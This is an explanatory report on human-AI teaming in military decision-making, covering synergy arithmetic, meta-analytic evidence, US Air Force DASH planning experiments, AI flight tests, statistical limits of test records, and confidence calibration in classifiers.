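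When the person and the machine disagree, the person is right only 8 times in 26, or 31 percent, even though someone who is right 80 percent of the time overall has good reason for self-confidence. Always accepting the machine's answer in these cases would be right 69 percent of the time, and to do better, the person needs some sign of who is right in each case. For example, an analyst who has served in the area might recognise a grain silo that the machine has labelled as a launcher, and overrule the machine there while accepting its answer elsewhere.

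Independence is also a generous assumption. Fog, camouflage and a well-made decoy can fool a person and a machine alike. If the two keep the same accuracy but make more of their errors on the same cases, the team has less to gain and a harder job gaining it:

| Cases in 100 that both get wrong | Only the machine wrong | Only the person wrong | Disagreements the team must settle correctly to beat the machine | Best possible score |
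|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 8 | 18 | More than 69% | 98 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | More than 75% | 95 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | More than 86% | 92 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Impossible | 90 |

In the last row, the machine makes mistakes only where the person does too, so whenever they disagree, the person is wrong. Ryseff's bomb detector has the same problem with the roles reversed, because it finds only the bombs soldiers would have found anyway.

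A better machine is also harder for the team to improve on. If its accuracy rises from 90 to 98 percent while the person stays at 80 and the errors remain independent, the two disagree on about 21 cases in 100, and the person is right in fewer than 2 of them. The team now has to settle more than 92 percent of disagreements correctly to do better than the machine alone. Something similar probably happened to centaurs. The engine's mistakes became so rare that hardly anyone could pick them out, even though the people hadn't got worse at chess.

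### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested for synergy by pooling experiments that each measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 results to combine.

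Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
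| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| ... when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| ... when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| ... when the person is the stronger member | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| ... when the machine is the stronger member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The average team therefore achieved augmentation but not synergy. Judged only on the qualities the experimenters measured, the stronger member alone would have done better than the team. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the loss, because journals would be more likely to favour reports of successful teamwork.

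The synergy results vary widely, and differences between the experiments, rather than chance, account for nearly 98 percent of that variation. A commander therefore can't use the average of −0.23 to predict how a particular team will perform, and the splits in the table are more informative.

In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, since a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in the routine parts. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three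 experiments gave each side its own part of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results, the true effect could easily be a loss.

Military work includes both kinds of task. Confirming or rejecting the label that Maven puts on a vehicle is a decision. Drafting a course of action with a language model is closer to creation, although choosing among the drafts is a decision.

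Results differ most according to whether the person or the machine is better at the task alone. One set of experiments in the pool tested different tasks with the same design, the same source of participants and a machine that was 73 percent accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the team scored 69, below the machine alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the team scored 90, above both people and the machine alone.

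A rough calculation suggests why the team scored below the machine on the reviews. If their errors were independent and people kept every answer on which they agreed with the machine, people and the machine disagreed on about 48 percent of reviews. The team needed to resolve 69 percent of those disagreements correctly to match the machine, but its score implies that it got about 60 percent right.

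Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Someone who knows birds, for example, would also know which birds they find hard to tell apart. The experiments also fit a simpler explanation. The person had the final say in more than 95 percent of the systems in the pool, so a person weaker than the machine could make the team do worse than the machine alone by choosing their own answer too often.

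Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the machine's answer and showing them the machine's confidence in it, made no significant difference on average. The result for explanations supports Ryseff's doubts about them.

The experiments predate current models by more than three years, so their averages are a limited guide to teams in late 2026. Machines have since overtaken people at many more tasks, which should move more teams into the last row of the table, where the losses were greatest. But a person can now question a language model and have it revise its work, while most of these experiments gave people little more than a prediction to accept or reject. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro argues that this back-and-forth makes generative AI a better partner than earlier systems. She also warns that organisations tend to overestimate how well their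 existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. A military that tests only the combined team can't tell whether either member is holding it back.

### Did people have a fair chance to learn?

An analyst who has used a machine for a year may know where it fails, but a volunteer who first used it ten minutes ago does not. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the poor average reflects this difference. They checked all 74 papers for whether participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

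The criticism of the design is convincing. People who never learn the right answers can't discover, for example, that the machine is bad at night-time images, so they have little basis for settling a disagreement with it. Even with feedback, a machine that is right 90 percent of the time would make only about three errors in 30 cases.

The evidence for feedback as a remedy is weaker. Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, but the plausible ranges for both figures and for the difference between them include zero. The pattern is clearer in experiments that gave people explanations of the machine's answers. In those, synergy was −0.31 without feedback, a reliable loss, and +0.30 with it, although the second estimate is based on 24 results and could also be zero. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only people who can check them against the truth. The 2016 Army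 experiment on transparent agents is consistent with this.

None of the 74 studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the features that Vaccaro's team had recorded but couldn't check others, and they call their results tentative. They also looked at three studies with data on individual cases and found that, over time, people learned to follow a better machine when they had useful signals. People who learn only to follow a better machine will match its performance, but synergy requires them to learn when not to follow it as well.

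Berger and colleagues mention another way to achieve synergy, which is to collect the person's and the machine's judgments separately and combine them statistically. The gains from this method are well documented, but it works only if the formula uses more information than the two answers. In the missile-launcher example, a formula given only the two answers and the overall accuracy of each side could do no better than always choosing the machine's answer. If it were also given each side's confidence, it could sometimes choose the person's.

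Feedback will be harder to provide in war than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is noisy or late. Troops may not reach the site of a strike for months, if ever, and a strike on the wrong building can look like a success. Exercises are a better place to learn because the organisers know where the targets are.

### Teams that check other people's work

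In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI on a job that consists largely of finding errors. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science paper. The teams had to reproduce the paper's main numbers from the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further tests of its conclusions. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves.

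| | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI assistance made no significant difference to the reproduction rate, the time taken or the number of minor errors found. But the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could change a paper's conclusions) as the people working alone. In later focus groups, members of the AI-assisted teams said that the AI had sped up their work, although on average they had been no faster.

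The result for major errors is worrying but not settled. The number varied widely from team to team, and the people-only teams that used the statistics program Stata did much better than everyone else. The AI-assisted and people-only teams didn't differ significantly on another measure, the share of known errors that a team missed. The experiment also can't test synergy in the strict sense, because the AI-led teams still contained people, who worked under rules that handicapped them.

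The 37 percent is also out of date. The events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Models in late 2026 can carry out long programming tasks by themselves, so an AI-led team would probably do far better today. But a stronger AI wouldn't automatically make the people working with it better at finding what it missed. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants may have handed some of their responsibility to the AI. If so, the problem could get worse as the AI becomes more convincing.

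### When is synergy likely?

A team can improve on its better member only if the other member has something to add. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) names two possible sources of this addition, different information and different capabilities. Centaur chess teams had only different capabilities, because both partners could see the whole board. When engines caught up with people in long-range planning, the human partner had little left to offer. A staff officer can have information that image software lacks, such as a radio report that a friendly unit has just moved into a village. Making the software better at recognising vehicles wouldn't remove that advantage, although feeding it the radio report might.

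Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, turn the research into a framework for designing teams, organised around how a group reasons, remembers, pays attention and coordinates all three. For attention, they would have the machine watch constantly for routine signals, which tired people miss, while people investigate anything strange or ambiguous. For reasoning, to take another example, the machine would check for inconsistencies while people weigh competing values and take responsibility.

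They expect the largest gains in complex, uncertain tasks where people and machines make different errors. They argue that a machine alone often does best at highly structured tasks, and that people keep an advantage in open-ended strategy that depends on unspoken context. The arithmetic supports the emphasis on different errors, but different errors only make a gain possible. In the missile-launcher example, the errors are independent, yet the team still does worse than the machine alone if it settles disagreements by tossing a coin.

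Gonzalez and colleagues therefore want a team to decide in advance what happens when its members disagree. For instance, the machine would pass a case to a person when its confidence fell below a certain level, and a critical action would need both to agree. If the software and an analyst must both identify a launcher before a strike, the team avoids many false alarms but misses a real launcher whenever either one fails to identify it, so the right rule depends on which mistake is worse.

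The framework synthesizes earlier work rather than reporting a new test, and part of it fits poorly with the evidence. Gonzalez and colleagues say that the "sweet spot" for teams includes classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty. Many such tasks ask people to choose among set options, and Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss on tasks of that kind. Both can be right if the gains come from particular cases, such as the bird images, in which the person is good enough to know when to overrule the machine. A planner still can't assume that an uncertain classification task will suit a team. The advice to divide up roles is sensible, but only three experiments in the Vaccaro pool support it.

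### How closely do these tasks resemble military ones?

In some respects, the experiments closely resemble military use. A volunteer who sees an image and a machine's label, then gives a final answer, does much the same thing as a soldier who reviews a box on Maven's map. One task in the Vaccaro pool even involved classifying satellite images. Such experiments are a reasonable guide to how people handle a machine's suggestion when they have no other information.

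Combat differs from these experiments in ways that could make synergy more or less likely. Many experiments used students or online workers, while a trained analyst may be more like the participants who were good at identifying birds. Soldiers can also have information that the machine lacks, which should make synergy more likely. But an enemy chooses what the team sees. Unlike the hotel reviewers, an army can study the weaknesses of both the machine and the person checking it, then build decoys that fool both and so increase the errors they share.

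The choice of score also matters. Simple accuracy counts a missed launcher and a strike on a farm truck as one error each, although their consequences are very different. It can also mislead when real targets are rare. If 10 objects in 1,000 are launchers, a machine that labels everything harmless is 99 percent accurate but finds none of them. A team that finds eight of the launchers and raises 20 false alarms is only 97.8 percent accurate, but a commander would much prefer it.

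Pressure and danger can make people rely more or less on a machine's advice. Gonzalez and colleagues report that people rely less on AI when the stakes are high, and that their trust can drop sharply after they see it make an error. Under time pressure, they may rely on the machine for speed, or bypass it if it slows them down. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, lists further demands that come with robots: physical safety, coordination in space and the need to adapt in real time. These do not arise in tasks such as labelling pictures. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes, and may not apply to long-term or high-stakes work. Tests with military staff, such as the US Air Force's planning experiments, are closer to real conditions.

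Vaccaro and colleagues could include a task only if the person and the machine could each attempt it alone, which excludes some military teams. A pilot with a robot wingman can do things that no pilot could do alone, even if neither becomes more accurate. Maven also allowed the 18th Airborne Corps to use fewer staff, a benefit that would not show up in a measure of accuracy per decision.

When law or policy requires a person to decide, the practical test is augmentation, meaning whether the team does better than the person alone. The machine's accuracy on its own is still worth measuring. If the machine identifies 90 percent of targets correctly and the team 86 percent, the team makes four more errors per hundred decisions than the machine would alone. The armed force can then look for a better way to settle disagreements between person and machine while keeping the person in charge.

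## What have tests of military teams found?

Published tests show that software makes military planners much faster. In one US Air Force experiment, the best tool also produced workable plans about twice as often as people did. But no published result from these tests appears to compare teams of people and software with the software alone, so outsiders can't tell whether the people made the plans better or worse.

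### What a sound test compares

A sound test of a human-machine team compares people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. All three should get the same problems, or problems known to be equally hard. A crew can't come to the same problem fresh twice, so half the crews should start with the machine and half without it. If every crew uses the machine second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

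Testers should also score the mission's outcome, because time per plan is easier to measure but matters more in some missions than in others. For example, if software cuts planning time from 16 minutes to 2, the time saved may decide whether a strike succeeds against a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but it changes very little when the target is a bridge that the aircraft need an hour to reach.

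Testing each member of a team separately does not replace testing the whole team. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing for Pentagon testers, describes a rescue team in which a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. Even if each does well alone, the team can lose patients if the robot fetches survivors in the order the drone finds them, because someone with a broken wrist may reach the medic before someone who is bleeding to death. The fault is in the handoff between the drone and the robot, so a test of either one alone would miss it.

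A mission can also succeed even though the machine performed badly, because a person made up for it. Wojton and colleagues therefore want testers to record the outcome, what each team member brings to the mission, such as training or sensors, and how the members share information and work during it. This is expensive because a machine can log its own actions, but someone has to record the person's by hand, as Brookings points out.

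### Workload, awareness and reliance

Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. A common measure is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, lists it alongside electrodermal activity, the small electrical changes in the skin that come with sweating. Skin sensors can take readings throughout a flight without interrupting the pilot, but they can't easily distinguish worry about the software from worry about a missile.

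Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Testers can measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator, for example, which drone is low on fuel. Lower workload is an improvement only if awareness doesn't drop, because an operator who accepts every suggestion from the machine has little work to do but may have lost track of the battle.

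For catching errors, the most useful measure is whether people rely on the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An overall acceptance rate doesn't show this. Suppose that a tool produces 100 plans, of which 80 are valid, and two operators each accept 80 of them:

| | Valid plans accepted (of 80) | Flawed plans accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 76 | 4 | 80 |
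| Operator B | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Operators A and B each accept 80 of 100 plans from a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, so on average their reliance matches its reliability. But Operator A stops 16 of the 20 flawed plans, while Operator B accepts valid and flawed plans at the same rate and so stops only 4. Testers can see this difference only if they know which plans are flawed, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors themselves.

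### The first two DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning teams in a series of events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). At each event, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other weapons during a fight. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the three events in 2025 dealt with one.

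DASH-1, an Air Force exercise in April 2025, tested software that helps battle managers work out which actions are possible and permitted in a given situation, from attack to rescue. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar ones with the new software. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that teams with the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with errors "on par" with theirs. The scenarios weren't identical, and everyone used the software second, so practice could explain part of the gain in speed, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

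The task in DASH-2, held in July 2025, was to match a target with the best available weapon. Major General Robert Claude said people needed about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. By those figures, the software finished its set of plans 120 times faster and was 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the 400-fold figure. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The public accounts don't explain the difference.

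All of these figures measure how fast the software produced plans, which a person still has to check. If checking takes a minute per plan, the team needs just over ten minutes for ten plans and is only about 1.6 times as fast as people alone. If the operator checks only the top three, the team needs just over three minutes and is about five times as fast.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, more than anyone could read. The tools ranked their solutions, so the important figure is how many of the top few were valid, but the Air Force does not appear to have published it.

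In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley said the software was about as accurate as people. Claude was more cautious and said some of the plans would not have worked, such as one that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The two statements are compatible, because people make errors too. But a plan like this can have the right aircraft, enough fuel and a powerful enough warhead, so only someone who checks the sensor against the weather forecast will notice the problem.

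A single software correction could have raised the share of one company's recommendations that were valid from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Such a fault is easy to fix once testers find it. Until then, it can spoil thousands of plans in the same way, so asking the software for more options offers little protection.

The scenario also included weapons that Air Force staff rarely handle, such as Army missile-defence batteries and Navy destroyers. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that the event had widened the range of options to consider, but admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Any team that hopes to gain from a machine's wider knowledge faces this difficulty, because people are often least able to check the suggestions that add most to what they know.

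### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

In DASH-3, a test held in September 2025, military personnel and software drew up fuller courses of action that included supporting forces, such as refuelling aircraft. The personnel, from the American, Canadian and British forces, took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

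In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained much of the gap between the human planners and the AI tools. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including tables of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.

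The 48 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their usual work. It may be a better guide to a war in which staff face unfamiliar problems with little time. But the developers of the best tool had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. In a war, someone would have to keep doing this as new information arrived, and the time of less than a minute doesn't include that work.

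The 97 percent is also the best result from seven development teams, and the best of several scores tends to be higher than the winner's true rate. Suppose all seven tools had a true rate of 85 percent and evaluators scored 30 plans from each. The highest score would average about 93 percent by luck alone. The winning company's careful data preparation probably also contributed to its score, and an armed force would naturally want to buy the best tool. But it should test the winner again on new problems before relying on the 97 percent.

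DASH-3 also gave little evidence about the error that Claude had described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced some of its effects themselves, such as a closed airfield. This tests whether a plan can cope with a delay, but not whether the software has stopped choosing infrared weapons for targets under cloud.

Ohlund said the organisers saw no hallucinations, which are incorrect or irrelevant outputs that language models can produce. Even so, none of the tools was ready for operational use.

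### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an event called MASH, a name that adds "Multi" to DASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another chose the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces. In each run, the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

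Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that a week earlier one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool the team could complete five or six. But by then the operators had a week's practice, and developers had been sitting behind them and changing the software in response to their comments. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way.

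When tools work in a chain, their errors add up. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and no later tool repairs an earlier mistake, 73 percent of the final plans are right. If each tool is right 97 percent of the time, 91 percent of the plans are right. A person who sees only the final plan may have to find an error made two steps earlier.

The Air Force held another DASH event in July 2026 and reported on it in September. A mixed crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel worked with and without the companies' tools, and the organisers measured each run as it happened. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the laboratory's lead scientist for the event as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but the article gives no figures for workload, speed or accuracy.

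Ohlund wants future events to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more realistic but harder to score, because evaluators couldn't just mark a plan as valid or invalid. They would have to play out the plans and compare the results, which would be closer to scoring the mission itself.

### The missing comparison

The Air Force describes all of these events as tests of human-machine teams, but its published accuracy figures describe the software:

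| Event | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Baseline; no error rate | Errors on par with people's | Decisions seven times faster; no error rate |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds; accuracy on par with people's | No error rate |
| DASH-3 | 48% valid, in 19 minutes | 97% valid from the best tool, in under a minute | No error rate |
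| MASH | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | No figures | Five or six tasks in that time; no error rate |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | No figures | No figures |

There is good evidence of augmentation in speed. Synergy remains untested in public, because no public test has compared the team's accuracy with the software's.

The DASH-3 result makes this gap important. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point to build from, but operators can also damage a plan by building on it. If they repaired all 3 flawed plans in 100 but introduced new flaws into 5 valid ones, the team would do worse than the software alone. This is a realistic concern because the average team in the civilian experiments did worse than its better member.

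An Army exercise came closer to measuring the outcome of a mission. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in a large mock battle at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that the brigade could issue a first warning order in less than half an hour, and that its battalions had their defences ready 72 hours early. The battalions used the extra time to rehearse and add obstacles, and the defence held. The brigade also used AI to process more than 25,000 reports in ten days.

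However, the brigade did not use the models to develop courses of action. Bell said the models don't really understand three-dimensional space, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). This was a commander's judgment of the tools the brigade had, and it doesn't contradict the DASH-3 result, which came from purpose-built software and carefully prepared data. The exercise had no comparison battle without AI, so we can't tell how much the software contributed to the successful defence.

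### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Tests of AI in air combat began with a contest between people and machines. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from eight companies flew simulated F-16 fighters at close range. The winning software, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The programme manager called the simulation a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

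Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the software had perfect information about the state of the fight, which the organisers could only partly reproduce for the pilot. The Washington Times (2024) adds that the software had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe in training. A real pilot has to search for an opponent and avoid a collision, so the 5–0 score is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a fight between real aircraft.

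In December 2022, software from four developers flew a modified F-16 called the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board. The flights had no major problems, but the results differed in some ways from the simulations, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

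*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that no safety pilot had to switch off the software during the dogfights. Officials did not say whether the software or the human pilot won. They presented the flights mainly as evidence that machine-learning software could control a fighter safely, which was a new and important result. But a safety pilot who is ready to take over has a different job from a pilot who depends on the software while doing something else.

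The same programme studied that second job in L-29 training jets. The software was meant to handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle, and cockpit sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses for signs of trust. The War Zone reports that in earlier DARPA tests, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would put the aircraft in danger. Software can't help a pilot who switches it off, so a test that scored only its flying would miss this problem.

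### What the robot wingman flights measured

Most published flight tests of Collaborative Combat Aircraft concern the aircraft and their software. The U.S. Air Force said in August 2025 that it was using prototypes to evaluate airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission system integration (*Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*).

In February 2026, a YFQ-42A flew its first semi-autonomous mission, accurately carrying out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours (UAS Vision, *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*). The same month, a YFQ-44A completed a set of tests with one company's autonomy software and switched to another company's in flight (Cranny-Evans, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*). These flights tested whether the aircraft followed commands from people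 or software, but not whether a person would notice if a correctly executed command had been a mistake.

Military users became more involved later in the year. An April exercise tested operating and supply procedures for the drones, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*. In July, a YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force said this test emphasised human oversight of weapon release. In August, the Air Force tested portable control stations under deployment-like conditions to see how easily crews could move them and how adaptable their software was.

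None of these accounts appears to report how often a pilot caught a wingman's error, or how much the extra work affected the pilot's own flying. Testers could measure both by having the same pilots fly matched missions with and without wingmen, and by feeding the drones some false sensor readings. They could record how many errors the pilots caught, how long that took and whether each mission succeeded. A third set of missions, with the drones handling the same decisions alone, would show whether the pilot's supervision improved the result.

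### How much can a clean test record prove?

Even a well-designed test can say little about rare failures unless it is very large. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers set this chance at 5 percent:

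(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

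| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about 47,000 if one trial fails.

Over the course of 21 test flights, engineers on the X-62A programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, so the flights were not identical trials. Strictly speaking, the count of trials restarts after each change that could affect behaviour. Even 21 independent, identical trials without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 13 percent.

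Low failure rates matter because armed forces use these systems so often. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran with Maven's help. Across that many targets, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean 130 failures, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one or two. Completing 300 trials without a failure could not rule out a rate just below 1 in 100.

Developers can quickly run software by itself through 30,000 simulated missions, but testing a team takes much longer because its human members work in real time. The simulations in DASH-2 lasted 45 minutes each, so 30,000 of them would take one crew 22,500 hours, or more than two and a half years without a break. The crew would also tire, learn and get used to the scenarios, so later trials would no longer be testing the same team.

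The trials must also differ from one another. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, running one scenario 30,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a system completes 30,000 trials without a failure, 300 of them in fog. The overall failure rate is then below about 1 in 10,000, but the foggy trials show only that the rate in fog is below about 1 in 100. If an enemy chooses to attack in fog, the weaker limit applies.

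Testers can't cover every combination of weather, terrain, equipment and enemy behaviour, and Brookings notes that a system that keeps learning can make earlier tests irrelevant. Pentagon policy requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but realism doesn't remove these limits. Testers can learn more from a few trials by choosing conditions in which they expect the system to fail. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how often the system would fail in a war, because nobody knows in advance how often the enemy will create those conditions.

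## Can a machine tell when it is wrong?

Tests can't show how often a system will fail in a war, so it would help if the machine gave a warning when it was about to make a mistake. Systems that recognise objects or signals already attach a confidence score to each label, and designers can have the machine hand low-scoring cases to a person, which engineers call deferral. This works well on input that resembles the system's training data, but on unfamiliar input, accuracy can collapse while the scores stay high, and the machine then doesn't hand over the cases that a person most needs to see.

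The problem is simplest to study in object recognition, because each label is either right or wrong. It is harder to study in robots that predict their own success at a task and in chatbots that state how sure they are.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A neural network that classifies images calculates a raw score for every label on its list. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

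confidence in a label = *e*^(its score) ÷ sum of *e*^(score) over all labels

Suppose a network has only three labels:

| Label | Raw score | *e*^(score) | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| Truck | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Grain silo | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The network labels the object a launcher with 84 percent confidence. Nobody has compared that figure with how often such labels are right, so it may not be the probability that this one is right. The percentages for all the possible labels add up to 100 only because the formula divides each score by the total.

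If all three raw scores were ten points lower, at −6, −8 and −9, the percentages would be the same. Softmax measures how much better the leading label fits than the others on the list, so it can't show that none fits. When the object is a combine harvester, which isn't on the list, the network still divides 100 percent among launcher, truck and silo.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that a classifier of bird photographs wrongly accepted 16 percent of birds from species outside its list as species on the list. Among the unlisted birds that it scored at 90 percent confidence or more, it wrongly accepted 44 percent.

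Training can also push a network's confidence scores too high. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of the time were more confident than accurate, while a small network from the 1990s was not. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. In one large network, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 percent late in training, even as the network's probabilities became less accurate.

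### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration, an exact match between confidence and accuracy, as follows for every confidence level *p* from 0 to 1:

P(label is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

The most common measure of how far a system falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers take cases with known answers, sort them into bands by confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each band:

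ECE = sum over all bands of (band's share of cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose software makes 1,000 detections. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 90 percent, and 90 percent of those are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 60 percent, and 60 percent of those are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If only 80 percent of the first group were right, that group would have a gap of 0.10. Because it contains 0.8 of all detections, the ECE would be 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

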